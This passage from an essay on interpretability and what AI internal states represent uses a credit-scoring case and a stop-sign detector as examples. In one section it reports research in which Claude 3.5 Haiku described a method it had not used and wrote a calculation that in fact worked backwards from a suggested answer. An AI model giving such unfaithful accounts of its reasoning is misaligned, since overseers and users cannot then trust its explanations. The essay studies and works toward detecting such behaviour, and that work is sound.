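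The features' labels come from the texts that activate them, so circuit tracing is better at showing how a state with a certain content contributes to an answer than at showing what gives the state that content. Cappelen and Dever could accept the whole Dallas experiment and still hold that the Texas features are about Texas because of how people used the word in the training texts.

### Why externalists still need to look inside

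Cappelen and Dever's second claim is that a system's insides don't determine what its states are about and that looking inside can't help us find out. The first part doesn't imply the second. Whether a banknote is genuine depends on who printed it, but someone still has to open a wallet to find out which notes are in it.

Their own theory, AI anchoring, also leaves a gap here. It ties SmartCredit's scores to the scores that human assessors gave in old credit cases, but nobody labelled the output of the unit that produced 13,483. If that output has content, something else must determine what the content is. Several other theories of content could apply, but only after someone has found the inner state and worked out what it does. Shea and Millikan consider what later parts of a system do with a state, and Neander considers what triggers it.

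Rabiza uses ideas from the philosophy of biology to describe how to do this. Researchers divide a system into parts and operations, work out which part performs which operation, and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. The handmade copy of the curve detectors, for example, tests whether the parts are enough to produce it. Such an account describes a part's functional profile, the full pattern of what activates it and what its activity does. Williams and colleagues add that no single division into parts is correct for every purpose. For Lucie, "postcode lowers the score" might be a better explanation than a list of 10,000 weights, even if an engineer needs the list.

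Inspection can also rule out rival contents, but only if the experiment separates them. Williams and colleagues discuss work by Harding, who in 2023 turned philosophers' criteria for content into recommendations for experiments. One of the methods Harding criticises trains a simple classifier to read a property from a network's activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until no such classifier can read the property. Harding objects that a change in the network's behaviour afterwards doesn't show that it had been using that property, because the method can't distinguish the supposed content from a confounding one. In a traffic-sign network, for example, removing everything that helps a classifier read "stop sign" would probably remove "red octagon" as well.

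As with concept activation vectors, finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode grammatical and other linguistic properties that their task doesn't require, and that a classifier's accuracy in reading a property is a poor guide to how much that property affects the model's behaviour. Lucie's income might be easy to read from a middle layer of SmartCredit and still have no influence on her score. History can't settle whether it does, because it doesn't show what the later layers do with the information. If they don't use it, it was not one of the considerations that led to the refusal, whatever the middle layer represents.

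Inspecting a network rarely settles what one of its states represents, so the externalist still has a role. Even knowing everything that triggers a state and everything it affects doesn't tell us which of its responses are mistakes. That is a reason to combine history with inspection, but Cappelen and Dever give no good argument for relying on history alone.

### Do people and models know their own reasons?

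People often explain their own choices wrongly, so the fact that we explain ourselves without brain scans supports Cappelen and Dever less than it seems to. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice and went on to explain why they had preferred it.

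These people gave reasons fluently, but not the ones that had influenced them. That might not matter much if Lucie wanted only a reasonable justification for the decision, but a plausible, false reason is worse than none if she wants to know whether she was refused the loan because of her postcode.

Still, the psychologists discovered these errors without examining brains, by rearranging stockings and switching photographs. Lucie's bank could similarly change only her postcode and run SmartCredit again. Behavioural tests like these can expose a false reason without anyone inspecting the system's internals, as long as somebody thinks of the right thing to change. That is difficult with 100,000 inputs that may interact, and tracing the calculation can suggest which inputs to test first.

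StopSignDetector can only blink, but language models can state reasons in words, and researchers can compare those reasons with what the models compute. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It presumably learned this explanation from human-written text and its actual method from practice at predicting numbers.

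The model's written reasoning before an answer was sometimes accurate. On a problem with an easy square root, the steps it wrote matched the steps in the graph. On a problem with a cosine it couldn't calculate, the researchers suggested an answer in the prompt. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate number that would fit.

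*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) makes such comparisons more systematic by tracing selected words in a model's written reasoning and building a small graph for each sentence. A mismatch between a sentence and its graph is a warning sign that the written reasoning is unfaithful, but not proof, since the graph may also be wrong.

Researchers have also asked whether models have any direct access to their own states. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. A model could do well by knowing how similar models usually behave, much as someone who has read about the stocking experiment can guess that they tend to choose the item on the right. In 2025, Binder and colleagues introduced a stricter test, which checks whether a model predicts its own behaviour better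 than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. Another 2025 study planted states in a model and examined its reports about them. Lederman and Mahowald argued in 2026 that the results showed the model could notice that something had changed, but didn't show that it had direct access to what the planted state was about. A model would need that direct access to explain a decision, because a reason has to be about something in particular.

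### A red octagonal shop sign

Suppose StopSignDetector blinks at a red octagonal sign with the word "SHOP" on it. The sign isn't a stop sign, so either the network made a mistake or its blink represents red octagons.

Two imaginary networks can illustrate what each method could add. Each adds up points for what a picture contains and blinks if the total is above 6. The first gives 4 points for red and 4 for an octagon. The second gives 3 for red, 4 for an octagon and 3 for the word "STOP". Both give only 1 point for an octagon mostly hidden by leaves.

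| Picture | Network that ignores letters | Network that uses letters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 8, blinks | 10, blinks |
| Red octagonal shop sign | 8, blinks | 7, blinks |
| Blue octagon with the word "STOP" | 4, stays dark | 7, blinks |
| Stop sign with its outline mostly hidden | 5, stays dark | 7, blinks |

We can't tell from the blink at the shop sign which network we have. A feature visualisation might look the same for both. A saliency map might highlight the letters for the second network, but it wouldn't show whether the word matters or whether any white marks would have the same effect. An automatic search for the smallest change that turns off the light would probably find a faint pattern that we have no name for.

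Edited pictures are the best place to start. Changing only the word "SHOP" to "STOP" leaves the first network's score at 8 but raises the second's from 7 to 10. The light stays on throughout, so the researchers also have to record the score. They should also try other words and meaningless white shapes, because "SHOP" and "STOP" share three letters.

Circuit tracing could then show how the letters affect the score. In the second network, suppressing the features that respond to "STOP" should lower the score for a real stop sign by 3 points and not change the score for the shop sign. In the first, a classifier might still detect the word from an inner layer, but suppressing those features would not change the score. Together, the edited pictures and this test would distinguish a network that responds only to red octagons from one that also uses the word.

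They wouldn't settle whether the blink at the shop sign was a mistake. The first network's functional profile fits "red octagon", and the blink may well have been correct on Neander's theory, but it was an error on the intended-property theory. The second network is a better candidate for a stop-sign detector, since its score is higher for stop signs than for other red octagons. But its light comes on for both, so the score and the light might represent different things.
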